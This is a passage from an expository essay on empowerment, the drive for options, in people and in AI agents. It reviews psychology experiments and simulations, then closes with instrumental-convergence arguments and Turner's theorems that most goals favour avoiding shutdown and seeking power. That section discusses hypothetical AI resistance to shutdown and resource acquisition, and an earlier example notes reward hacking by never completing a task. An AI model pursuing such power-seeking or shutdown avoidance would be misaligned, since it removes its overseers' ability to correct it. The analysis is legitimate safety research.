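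An option drive would make people want money as a tool even when they had no particular use for it in mind. Like the ordinary tool theory, it implies that people should value money by what it can buy. Yet people often feel better off when wages and prices both rise by 5%, although they gain no options, an effect economists call money illusion. Habit and the drug theory can explain this more easily, because both involve attachment to money itself.

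A drive for options may well explain part of why people want money they have no plans for. But ordinary prudence also leads people to save such money, and when they must choose between more money and more options, they tend to choose the money.

### Power over other people

Power over people can expand a person's options much faster than money does under the first assumption. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and Hyland, 2025) describes a kind of empowerment that a person gains through others, by delegating tasks to them or drawing on collective resources. Suppose a manager has ten assistants and can give each one any of four tasks. She can bring about 4¹⁰ arrangements, just over a million, or 20 bits, and each further assistant adds 2 bits.

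These figures assume that the assistants always obey. If an assistant has two possible tasks and 90% of the time does the one she asks for, the assistant adds 0.53 bits instead of 1, as with the lamp's unreliable buttons. An assistant who ignores her adds nothing. So the first premise holds for power over others, at least while they obey. Albarracin and colleagues offer a theory of what power consists in, but their theory leaves open why people want it.

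If a single drive produces both the wish for power and the wish for choice, satisfying one wish should weaken the other. Inesi, Botti and colleagues tested this in 2011, in experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*. Participants read about a boss or an employee and imagined themselves in that role. They were then told they could buy ice cream or eyeglasses from a shop with three options or from one with fifteen. Those who had imagined being an employee were willing to drive farther or wait longer for the shop with fifteen, which offers 2.3 bits more choice, than those who had imagined being a boss.

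Conversely, people whom the researchers had deprived of choice expressed a greater desire for a powerful position. In further experiments, participants were content with either power or choice, and distinctly dissatisfied only if they had neither. Inesi and colleagues concluded that power and choice both satisfy a need for personal control.

The unifying argument predicts this substitution, but a more ordinary explanation is possible. People who feel bad about one thing may seek comfort in whatever comes next, which in these experiments was a choice or a position of power. Imagining oneself as an employee for a few minutes is also a weak stand-in for years of having no say at work.

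Power gives people both influence over others and autonomy, meaning freedom from the influence of others. Lammers and colleagues (2016) asked which of the two people want when they seek power. In nine studies with participants from Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced their power as autonomy wanted more power, but experiencing it as influence did not predict the desire for power. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, satisfied that desire.

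Freedom from interference and influence over others both increase empowerment, so an agent with a drive for options should value both. The manager's ten assistants give her 20 bits, which such an agent should find very satisfying. If influence doesn't satisfy people's wish for power, they want something narrower than empowerment, closer to the need for autonomy that some psychologists already list among the basic human needs.

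Other researchers have long held that some people want influence for its own sake. David McClelland, a psychologist who studied motivation from the 1950s on, treated the wish to have an impact on others as a motive that is stronger in some people than in others. This is hard to confirm from questionnaires or people's careers because influence usually brings other benefits, so economists have designed games in which it brings no other benefit.

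In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) put people in pairs in which only one person made decisions. By default, both received $12.30. The decider could instead pay up to $2 to set the other person's pay anywhere between nothing and $16.30. She knew her own pay in advance either way, so her autonomy was not at stake. She might have paid because she wanted the other person to be richer or poorer, so in a second part she chose between $12.30 each and the outcome she had bought, now offered as a fixed package. If she turned down the package, the outcome alone was not worth the price to her, and she must have valued setting the amount herself.

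About 28% of the participants gave up more than a tenth of their potential pay to decide, and showed no concern for how the money was distributed. The share with some taste for power rises to 36% when it includes those who also cared about the distribution. Another 47% took the most money for themselves. The 28% didn't use their power in any consistent way, and the amounts they chose covered almost the whole range.

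Pikulina and Tergiman then changed the game. In one version, paying meant that a computer would set the other person's pay at random, and almost nobody bought power. This fits empowerment well, because buyers could determine the exact amount in the original game but nothing in the new one. In another version, the recipient was a charity. The range of amounts, and therefore the empowerment, was the same as in the original game, but again hardly anyone paid for power alone. The buyers in the original game apparently wanted to decide for another person, and a general drive for options doesn't explain that.

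Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, point out that the deciders in this game always had some influence over the other person and could only buy more. They designed a test that compares having influence with having none. A participant first chose repeatedly between two ways of paying two strangers: 2,000 points each, or 3,000 points to one and a smaller amount to the other. The researchers adjusted the smaller amount until the participant seemed indifferent between the two options. She then faced the same two options for two new strangers, and could pay to make the choice herself or accept money to let someone else make it. All her decisions were private, so she couldn't win anyone's admiration.

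Researchers recruited 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. For 1,514 of them, they found the amount of money at which the person was indifferent between choosing one of two distributions and leaving the choice to someone else. Of these, 41.4% paid to decide, giving up 8.2% of their endowment on average, and 18.8% paid to avoid deciding, giving up 4.7% on average. The other 39.8% would not pay for either. Choosing between two distributions gives a person 1 bit of empowerment and leaving the choice to someone else gives none, so a drive for empowerment would explain why some people paid to decide but not why others paid to avoid it.

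The people who paid more to decide also put less weight on equality, and were more inclined to favour strong leaders and hierarchies between social groups. That pattern is hard to explain if the first group merely liked choosing, as people do when they pick between two equally good pictures. The test also has a weakness, because a participant who seems indifferent may really be torn, and may want to think the matter over herself.

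In *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), 193 students chose how much power to buy over a partner's earnings. They could spend up to $2, and the more they spent, the further they could change the earnings. Suppose each dollar allows a change of up to $2 in either direction. A student who spends $1 and then raises her partner's earnings by $1 could have done so for 50 cents, so half of the power she bought went unused. On average, students left 24% of their power unused. In rounds where they could both raise and lower earnings, they still left 13% unused.

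Gidseg also ran the game with worthless points that appeared on the screen beside the partner's earnings. The 28% of students who only ever raised their partners' earnings bought about as much power over points as over money. The 10% who only ever lowered their partners' earnings bought less power over points if they had already played for money, presumably because they wanted to do real damage. It made no difference whether the partner would find out who had decided, or whether the student knew her decision would count.

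Paying for an option that one knows to be useless would be good evidence of an option drive, and this comes close. However, the 37% of students who sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their partners' earnings left power unused most often. They left it unused in over 40% of their purchases, compared with about 16% for those who only raised earnings. People who haven't decided what to do have an ordinary reason to buy a wide range of options. Gidseg can largely exclude confusion, since every student had to pass a quiz on the rules and the waste didn't decline with practice. Boredom is harder to exclude, because buying power was the only activity in the game.

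The students who only raised earnings bought more power to raise them than to lower them, even when the game was played for worthless points. Empowerment doesn't explain this difference, because it is measured in bits, which don't distinguish raising from lowering.

These results are compatible because Lammers and colleagues studied what satisfies the wish for power, while the economists measured what remains of that wish when autonomy is not at stake. An option drive could explain much of the wish for autonomy. It explains the remaining taste for influence only in part, because that taste depends on having another person to influence, and because nearly a fifth of people would pay to avoid making the decision.

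### Status

People can have status without power or money, like a retired nurse whom everyone in the village admires. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. It reviews a broad range of research and concludes that people's self-esteem, well-being and mental and physical health appear to depend on their status, and that people do many things to manage it.

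Anderson and colleagues also considered whether people want status only because they need to belong, as some theorists had suggested. They found that the desire for status did not seem to come merely from this need. They observed its importance across cultures, ages, personalities and both sexes, and judged it to be fundamental. But an option drive would also make people everywhere want status, because respect brings help, partners and the benefit of the doubt in every society.

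Status that brings no further benefit can help test whether people want status only for the options it gives them. In *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004), Huberman, Loch and Öncüler ran a two-stage contest. The winner of the first stage received public recognition, with applause, and money was at stake in the second. Participants gave up some of their expected earnings for the applause. It gave them no advantage in the rest of the game, so they apparently valued it for itself. However, they may have hoped to impress people they would meet again, or learned from experience that recognition is usually worth having.

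Men once risked their lives in duels over insults, even though death reduces empowerment to zero. The drive for options may still explain many duels, because a man who refused to fight might lose his friends, his commission and his chances of marriage. But it doesn't explain why people care how they will be remembered after they die, since a good reputation can't give the dead more options.

"Status" may also refer to two different things. In 2001, the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White distinguished dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which people freely give to those whose skill or knowledge they want to learn from. Anderson and colleagues' definition fits prestige because it includes voluntary deference. A chimpanzee's rank rests largely on dominance, so the example from 2005 concerns something closer to power over others.

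Many people care a great deal whether their status comes from skill or fear. Some would be proud to gain it through skill but ashamed to gain it through fear, and others seem to enjoy being feared. A person who wanted only options would not care, as long as both kinds of status gave her the same options. This difference suggests that people have at least one motive directed at how others regard them, which may have evolved because regard is useful. An option drive therefore explains the pursuit of status less well than the pursuit of money or power.

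### Cannell and Byrnes on inborn drives

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI and the brain, have debated online whether one drive could explain the pursuit of money, status and power. Cannell, who proposes building AI systems that empower people, argues that the desires for power, status, knowledge and even fun come from a drive for empowerment. Byrnes thinks many of these desires are separate inborn drives.

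Cannell argues that people can come to care about status without their genes encoding anything about it. On this account, a baby learns to control its limbs because it seeks control over whatever affects its future. Its parents' beliefs and moods affect its future enormously, so it tries to influence them for the same reason. As the child comes to understand other minds, this grows into a concern for what people think of it.

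Byrnes points out that behaviour that happens to increase empowerment can be inborn, learned from experience, or the product of reasoning and culture. He suggests five kinds of evidence for telling these apart. One is behaviour that appears before an animal could have learned or worked out its use, such as baby mice running from an approaching bird the first time they meet one. Cannell accepts that this reaction is mostly inborn.

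A second kind is behaviour whose benefits come too late for an animal to learn it by trial and error. Young animals play at fighting and become better fighters as adults, perhaps years later. Cannell replies that an agent needs empowerment as a present substitute for such distant benefits. He describes a cat and a dog in his home that learned a chasing game. The cat came to avoid being caught because that left it pinned down and helpless, while the dog gained control by catching it.

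That may explain how the game developed, but Byrnes asks why young animals play when they could rest. What will be empowering depends on circumstances that a newborn can't know. A lock pick may add options in a city but is only extra weight on a remote mountain. Newborn bats flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Cannell attributes most of this difference to the shape of the arms, and says that an agent seeking options would learn to flap in a bat's body and flail in a baby's.

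Empowerment measured over the next few steps can reward a baby for discovering that its arm moves a rattle, so Cannell may be right about much early learning. But empowerment can't reward practice for a fight next year unless the animal can look a year ahead. If evolution built in a preference for movements that will matter later, that preference is more specific than a drive for options.

Byrnes's third kind of evidence is heritability. Some people care much more about status than others do, and he believes the difference depends partly on genes and little on intelligence or family. If people wanted status only because it is useful, we would expect them to differ less in how much they want it. Cannell replies that genes could change the balance between curiosity and the desire for options, making one child bookish and another ambitious.

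His reply leads to a prediction that neither of them tests. If status-seeking came from a general drive for options, people who care most about status should also tend to care about money and other sources of control. *Motives validation*, a survey of 500 people in Britain, provides some indirect evidence. It used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Status, hoarding, curiosity and play came out as separate factors, along with ten other motives. This result fits Byrnes's view slightly better. However, the researchers started from a list of fifteen specific motives that did not include a general wish for options, so such a wish was unlikely to show up in the results. People can also acquire separate habits that serve a single drive.

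Fourth, Byrnes looks for cases where behaviour that usually brings power persists even when it brings none. For example, people feel envy or anger towards characters in novels, who can do nothing for them or to them. He concedes that people might have learned a general rule but not its exceptions. The same possibility weakens the evidence from applause and from worthless points.

The last kind of evidence comes from the body. Laughter is an involuntary reaction with equivalents in other animals, and rats still play after surgeons have removed the cortex, the part of the brain that does most of the learning and planning. Both findings are good evidence that play has an inborn basis. Byrnes says he knows of no comparable finding for status, such as a place in the brainstem where stimulation makes people feel important.

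Cannell's view is partly compatible with Byrnes's. Cannell says that status-seeking is almost entirely learned, which contradicts Byrnes. But he also largely agrees with the suggestion that the genome makes people want status, curiosity and fun because these tend to lead to empowerment, and through it to reproduction. His reason is that full empowerment is too complex for a brain to calculate, so evolution had to supply approximations. Byrnes could accept nearly all of this second claim. In biologists' terms, it makes options the ultimate cause of the drives and leaves several separate drives as the proximate causes of behavior.

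Only the claim about learning would support the unifying argument's conclusion. Play is a poor case for that claim, and money is a much better one. Nobody is born wanting banknotes, and Cannell takes how quickly people grasp their usefulness as a sign that people also learn more direct estimates of empowerment. But children learn what coins can do by watching adults spend them, and a child who only wants sweets would learn it just as fast.

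## Building the drive into machines

A programmer can give a machine a drive for options, whether or not people are born with one. Salge and colleagues see this as a reason to study motivation in nature. Researchers could turn the mechanisms they find into formulas and build them into robots, which would then behave sensibly even when nobody had set them a task.

The argument for giving machines a drive for options rests on an analogy with animals. Natural selection favoured this drive in organisms because options help with whatever need comes next. A machine that will face unfamiliar tasks is in much the same position as an animal that will have unfamiliar needs, so by this argument we should give it the same drive.

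The claim about organisms is doubtful. Many people like to choose, but the evidence that they seek empowerment itself is much weaker. Salge and colleagues concede that a real animal would more likely avoid lava because it hurts than because it foresaw having fewer options. However, the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because if options help a machine with unknown tasks, they do so whether or not any animal seeks them.

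The claim about selection is plausible. Salge and colleagues argue that where conditions change faster than reflexes can evolve, it seems easier to evolve a few general mechanisms than separate behaviours for building bridges and stairs. But a good capacity to learn and plan is also a general mechanism, and the same reasoning supports it equally.

The comparison between machines and organisms is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can define a reward function for a machine. As Belikov notes, nature doesn't define one for organisms, so evolution must have given them preferences of some kind. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase its reward, and it can learn well without any further drive if it gets a reward after almost every action.

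Rare rewards are harder to learn from. Aubret and colleagues give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player scores only by finding objects or reaching a room's exit. An agent that tries actions at random will hardly ever score, so it has little to learn from. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, but these often have unexpected effects. What an agent learns for one task may also be useless for another. For example, an agent that can pick up a round object may fail with a square one. A drive that doesn't depend on the task might help with both problems.

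Curiosity is a more obvious choice for that drive than a desire for options, because an agent has to explore to find rare rewards. An agent that seeks empowerment may instead settle in the middle of a room, as one did in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' arena. It also has to know what its actions do before it can calculate their value. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent might avoid a place where the results of its actions seem random, when they seem random only because it hasn't explored the place enough to predict them.

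A designer who can list a machine's likely future tasks and their probabilities does not need to give it a special drive for options. The machine can plan for that list and keep the options that matter, like the person in Kreps's model. The argument for the drive is strongest when rewards are rare and nobody can write such a list.

### Balancing without instructions

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, tested what simulated machines would do if they had no goal except empowerment. One machine was a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it in a single movement. The agent had to swing the pole back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the top, then hold it there. The agent had five motor settings and knew how the pole would respond to each. At every step, it worked out which state each setting would lead to, calculated that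 state's three-step empowerment from the 125 possible sequences of three settings, and chose the setting with the highest result. The agent swung the pole up and kept it upright, with nearly the same movements as a controller designed to raise the pole as fast as possible.

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) explains that the upright position attracts the agent because its actions have the most influence there. A small push at the top decides which way the pole will fall, whereas at the bottom the pole tends to swing back whatever the agent does. Later versions worked similarly. In the 2017 version, the motor could apply any force within its range instead of five fixed ones. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), the pole reached the top after 10 to 13 seconds, depending on the version of the measure, and the agent then needed only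 tiny forces to hold it up.

Jung and colleagues also had an agent ride a simulated bicycle, again with a three-step horizon. The bicycle counted as fallen when it leaned more than 12 degrees, which left the agent with zero empowerment. The agent stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the cases where it fell, no rider could have recovered.

Their hardest machine was the acrobot, a two-part figure like a gymnast on a bar who can exert force only at the hips. With a five-step horizon, the agent swung the figure up and held it in a handstand, but it didn't discover how to balance. The researchers had used conventional methods to design a balancing action for it, because its other two actions were too crude to hold the position, and the drive led the agent to select that action at the top.

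These machines suit the drive unusually well because the natural goal in each case is to stay in a state where the machine's actions still have an effect. Jung and colleagues note that an agent seeking empowerment would fail if the task were to hold the pole at a slant. They did not give the agent the goal of balancing the pole, but they chose the shortest horizon that produced the behaviour they wanted, and adjusted the amount of noise by trial and error.

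In a further test, the agent had to learn how the pole moved. Its performance stabilised after three attempts of 500 steps each. RMAX, an established learning algorithm that was given the goal of raising the pole quickly, needed between 23 and 165 attempts, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states, but ended up somewhat better at the task. The drive explains only part of the agent's faster learning, because the agent also used a statistical model that generalised from one state to similar ones. RMAX had to visit each region separately and find out where the reward was as well as how the pole moved.

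### Digging, building and escaping

Salge and colleagues put an agent into a small world of blocks modelled on the game *Minecraft*. It could move in four directions, pick up or place one block at a time, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It had an exact model of what every action would do and looked 15 steps ahead. With twelve actions, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so for each possible next state the agent tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the different places it ended up in.

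The researchers gave the same drive to agents with different bodies and let each act for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and then used the blocks to build staircases. An agent that could fly treated the blocks as obstacles and destroyed many of them. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

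This last agent illustrates how one can value an option without using it. Its empowerment included all the places it could reach by digging, although going to any of them would have trapped it. A person may likewise value the freedom to resign from a job she would be foolish to leave. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure that counts only the places from which the agent could return.

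In a second experiment, a stream of deadly lava divided the world in two. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side, often within 50 turns. It did this without planning to build a bridge, because carrying a block gave it more options and placing the block over the lava gave it even more. The method depends on this kind of gradual improvement. If an agent had to give up a lot of empowerment for several steps before gaining any, choosing the best next state each time could leave it stuck.

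When lava spread across the whole surface, the agent's response varied between trials because random sampling led it to act differently early on. In most trials it stood on a raised block. In others it dug tunnels and closed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. It survived all of the roughly 50 trials. Salge and colleagues accept that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept it alive, but they argue that a designer would have needed separate rewards to make it dig caves and build bridges as well.

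The drive is less general than it sounds. The researchers counted only the agent's final position, so everything it built helped it move around. If the agent had sensed the blocks around it, it might have built something quite different. The worlds were also tiny, with at most 168 positions, and the agent had a perfect model of them.

Mohamed and Rezende's agents worked without a perfect model. They saw only images of small game worlds and received no external reward. In a corridor with flowing lava, an agent put down bricks to stop the flow. Another world contained a key and a door, and in a third a predator chased the agent. This was a technical advance, since an agent in the real world also has to work from what it sees. But the tasks were still small, and the agents looked only five steps ahead.

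Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi combined the drive with an ordinary task in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to move a can to a waste bin in a 10-by-10 grid. It could push the can, or first fetch a picking tool that made the can easier to steer. In one layout, the quickest method used the tool and took 15 steps. The agent lost one point for every step until it succeeded, so it learned nothing about the tool's value until it had finished the task.

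To guide it, the researchers added empowerment to the reward:

R̂ = R + βM,

where R is the task reward, M is the agent's empowerment in bits, and β is the weight that the designer gives to it. They also defined a narrower measure, object empowerment, which counts only the agent's influence on the can. A tool is useful if it gives the agent more object empowerment than its own body does. They argue that rewarding empowerment speeds up learning, though here the researchers decided which object mattered, a choice that in animals is part of what needs explaining.

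Setting the weight β too high can also discourage the agent from finishing its task. If an agent has 6 bits of empowerment and β is 0.2, the bonus is worth 1.2 points a step, which is more than the one point it loses by not finishing. If the episode ends when the can reaches the bin, the agent would score higher by never putting it there.

### Preparing for a change of goal

Instead of adding a bonus, a designer can require a certain standard on the task and maximise empowerment within that limit. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, define the result as

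Ē(s) = max I(Aʰ; S′ | s), subject to average Q(s, Aʰ) ≥ Q̄,

where Aʰ is a sequence of h actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it begins with that sequence and then does whatever is best for the task. The maximum is over only those ways of distributing probability among the sequences that reach the required average, Q̄.

Suppose an agent can take four routes to four different places. Two routes have an expected total reward of 10, and the other two have 8. With no requirement on the average reward, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If the average must be 10, only the two best routes count, which leaves 1 bit. If the average may be 9.5, the calculation can give the two worse routes a combined probability of one quarter. Empowerment is then 1.81 bits, so lowering the requirement slightly recovers most of the lost bit.

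Catenacci Volpi and Polani also calculate policies that trade reward against empowerment. They expect seeking empowerment to reduce reward somewhat in the short run, but to make up for the loss when goals change often and unexpectedly, or when an agent has to start moving before it knows its goal.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can reach the north exit through a central hall or down a long dead-end corridor. If the routes are equally quick, the hall is the better choice because it leaves the robot better placed if someone changes the destination. If the hall adds 2 steps but would save 30 after a change of destination, it is worthwhile when the chance of a change is more than about 7%. A robot that knows this chance can choose its route by ordinary planning, while one that doesn't can use a preference for empowerment as a substitute.

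It isn't always a good one. Suppose the robot's present task is equally easy from the room with the light dial and the room with the three doors. The limit on the task then rules out neither room, and the robot will prefer the dial, even if its next task is bound to involve food or water. The hybrid protects the robot's present goal but doesn't identify which options will suit the next one. The designer must also choose a standard for every state. Catenacci Volpi and Polani worked with simple grid worlds that the agent could observe completely, and they planned the agent's behaviour instead of having it learn.

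Researchers have also combined empowerment with reward in larger simulations. According to Catenacci Volpi and Polani, Leibfried and colleagues found that mixing the two improved the early performance of simulated ant-shaped and human-shaped robots. These robots are a harder test than a grid, but the benefit came at the start of learning, when almost any help with exploration is useful.

### Learning skills that can be told apart

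Skill discovery replaces the action sequences of the original measure with a limited set of longer behaviours. The agent receives a random label at the start of each attempt, say a number from 1 to 4, and follows a policy that depends on it. A decoder, like the one that Mohamed and Rezende use to estimate empowerment, sees the states the agent reaches and tries to guess the label. The agent's reward in a typical version is

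r = log2 q(z | s) − log2 p(z),

where z is the label, p(z) is the probability of drawing it, and q(z | s) is the probability the decoder gives it after seeing state s. At first all labels lead to much the same behaviour, so the decoder gives each a probability of 1/4 and the reward is zero. If the agent learns to go to a different corner of a room for each label, the decoder can identify the label with certainty, and the reward rises to 2 bits.

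An agent can estimate its empowerment without carrying out the behaviours it considers. If it practises them, it also learns skills it can use later, which addresses Aubret and colleagues' complaint that agents learn little they can reuse. They add that the order of learning matters, because a robot should learn to grasp an object before it learns to put it in a box.

The decoder rewards behaviours for being different, whether or not they are useful. An agent that stops in four slightly different places earns the full 2 bits if the decoder can distinguish them, just as an agent can earn bits from the settings of the dial. Designers can give the decoder only the features they care about, such as an object's position, but then they are again specifying part of the goal.

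It was still unclear in 2026 whether any of this would lead to more complex behaviour in larger systems. Belikov reviews empowerment, skill discovery and several kinds of curiosity and argues that each has characteristic failures. An agent seeking empowerment, for example, settles in one small area. Belikov proposes experiments that combine the objectives, limit the agent's energy so that it can't keep up such habits forever, and let it develop control of its body before it pursues goals. One aim of the proposed experiments is to find out whether agents would then show behaviour found in insects, such as play in bumblebees, which roll small balls without any reward.

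Work on language models has used empowerment to measure what agents can do, rather than to give them a drive to do more. Song and colleagues estimated it for language-model agents in this way in 2025.

### People and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a simplified game similar to *Minecraft*. Players collect materials, make tools, find food and water, and start again in a new world when they die. The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who played for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal.

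One type of agent was trained to look for unfamiliar situations, a form of information gain, and another to visit varied states, which increases entropy. For comparison, a third type received ordinary rewards for staying alive and for achievements such as making a tool. Thirteen copies of each type were trained for a million steps. None of the agents was rewarded for empowerment.

Adults explored best, but the agents with ordinary rewards matched them on the average number of achievements per life and beat the two intrinsically motivated types of agent on most scores. Agents needed more than 100 times as much interaction with the game as people did to reach similar performance. Training on a measure didn't reliably increase it. For example, the agents rewarded for variety ended up with less of it than the other trained agents, perhaps because they sought variety in their own abstract representation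 of the game, while the researchers measured it in categories people would recognise.

People with higher entropy and empowerment also had more achievements, but information gain showed no such relation. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy might be a good reward for agents early in exploration, and empowerment a better one later. This is reasonable to try, but the experiment didn't test it.

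The correlation with empowerment is weaker evidence about motives than it seems. The researchers calculated one-step empowerment for every state a player had experienced and added up the results. Each state included what the player was carrying, so making a new tool added new states to the total. The researchers also treated the results of actions a player had never tried as random, which gave unexplored states low empowerment. A player who progressed further would therefore tend to score higher on empowerment, whatever she was trying to do.

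The children's comments while playing hint at a different motive, the desire for a particular outcome, such as getting stone for a pickaxe. Among the ten who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who stated goals more often had more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is very small, and Lidayan and colleagues call the result preliminary. Most of the players also had experience of video games, and 77% of the children had played *Minecraft*, so they had a good idea of what might be worth making.

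### What people can tell us about machines

The human evidence is reason enough to try building the drive into machines. Many people seem to like choice, and they explore new worlds far more efficiently than these agents did. The drive may contribute to that efficiency, and an engineer can test this by training otherwise identical agents with and without it.

Researchers can also measure the drive for options in machines by comparing them with people. In Munuera and colleagues' experiment, the average participant would give up as much as 13 percentage points of her chance of a reward to choose freely between two pictures. That choice is worth 1 bit if the sensor reports which picture she selects. In the formula R̂ = R + βM, she therefore behaves as though β were 0.13 of a reward per bit. We could give a machine the same trade-off. A machine trained only on the rewards should take the better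 odds, while one with a drive as strong as hers should be indifferent when choosing freely lowers its odds by 13 points. It would be surprising, and worth investigating, if a machine that nobody had given such a drive still gave up rewards for useless choices.

But we can't predict that result from what we know about people. The agents in these experiments sought empowerment because programmers had written it into their rewards or their rules for choosing actions. If people are born with the drive, it came from natural selection, which is a different process from training a machine to do a task. If people learn it because having choices usually helps them, a machine might learn it in the same way, but that would depend on whether having choices helped it during training.

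Having many options doesn't show that a machine was seeking them. In Crafter, agents rewarded only for health and achievements had about as much empowerment as agents that looked for unfamiliar situations, and more than the children did.

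## Why agents with other goals may also seek power

A machine could try to gain control without having an option drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to bring someone coffee. If anyone switches it off on the way, the coffee won't arrive, so the robot has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't care about survival or like having choices.

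Some researchers object that machines need not have the instincts that make people seek power. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to have an innate drive for options, but it doesn't apply to Russell's example, in which the robot's only motive is to deliver the coffee.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that this reasoning applies to almost any goal. Their argument for instrumental convergence is roughly this:

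1. A capable agent has some final goal and does what it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Certain means, such as staying in operation and having resources, improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
3. So many capable agents are likely to pursue these means, whatever their final goals are.

As Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the usual list of such means also includes information, greater intelligence, keeping options open and keeping one's final goal unchanged. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from making it want as few as possible, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Omohundro and Bostrom said little about power itself, but most of these means increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, and later writers have put the argument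 in terms of power.

Even a harmless goal can lead an agent to seek power. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computer hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. To argue from instrumental convergence to a danger like this, we also have to assume that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good final goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, and that it is hard to be sure what goals a machine has before we use it.

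The second premise is plausible but vague. Resources would help an agent achieve some goals but not others, such as being switched off. To say that most goals favour staying in operation, we need a way to count goals.

### Nine end states against one

Turner and colleagues showed how to count the goals that favor keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or move to a hub, from which it can go to any one of nine end states and remain there. Shutdown is also an end state, so there are ten in all. A goal gives each end state a reward, and the agent is so patient that only the reward of the end state it reaches matters.

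Suppose the rewards are the numbers from 1 to 10, one for each of the ten states. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 10 in 362,880 of these, or one in ten, and the agent does best by shutting down only in those cases. In the other nine-tenths, the best state lies beyond the hub, so the agent should stay on.

We can reach the same result by swapping rewards, which also works in larger problems where we can't list every case. If a distribution of rewards makes shutdown the best state, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the other nine states means the agent should stay on. Each of the nine possible swaps gives a different distribution, so every distribution that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that favour staying on.

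The general theorem compares the sets of long-run outcomes that two choices leave open. If relabelling states can match the smaller set to part of the larger one, then at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This result allows the two counts to be equal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved the stronger result behind our nine-in-ten figure. If n suitable exchanges are available, at least n times as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

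Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends and the player can't reach any other outcome. Most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's actual score.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The world must have a finite number of states, and the agent must always know which one it is in. The agent must also follow an optimal policy, which even very good trained agents rarely do. The copy must be exact, and irregular chance events can easily prevent that.

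The result about shutdown also assumes an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. An impatient agent may behave differently. Suppose the hub itself gives no reward, so that shutdown gives reward from the first step and the other end states only from the second. If we draw the ten rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, the share of goals for which staying on is better is 0.9 times the discount factor γ. This is 89% when γ is 0.99, but only 45% when γ is 0.5.

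"Most" here means most permutations, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some permutations may be much more likely in practice, since designers try to choose good rewards. A designer who wants the agent to shut down can give shutdown the highest reward. Nine in ten is the share of shuffled goals that favour staying on, and the designer's chance of failing could be much higher or lower. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

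### Agents that are less than optimal

Turner and Tadepalli showed that this kind of count also applies to agents that aren't optimal, as long as we could redirect their decisions by changing some setting. They call such agents retargetable. The setting may be a reward function or almost anything else. Suppose a *Pac-Man* player reads a number from 1 to 6 and lets the ghost catch it only if the number is 1. The player isn't maximising anything, but it survives under five of the six settings. A player that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting will change what it does.

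"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rare rewards, an older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room. Placing rewards in other rooms doesn't make it leave, because it never finds them. An algorithm that explores the whole level can learn to go wherever the rewards are. Developers want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks, and the counting argument applies because of this flexibility. On this view, an agent may look safe only because it is too weak to resist shutdown.

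The prediction can still reverse depending on whether we count moves or outcomes. A player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible moves. Suppose that it will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If its settings attach values to moves, most settings will lead it to die, because four of the five moves lead to death. But if they attach values to what happens later, most settings will lead it to survive, because far more outcomes lie at the bottom of the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that choose by outcomes as the worrying kind, but also the more useful kind.

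### What an agent learns in training

Turner raised a more basic difficulty in a 2022 essay, which he and Tadepalli cite. He argued that reward changes an agent's neural network during training but does not ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in new situations. If so, counting reward functions shows what various rewards would favour, but doesn't directly show what a trained agent wants, or whether it wants anything.

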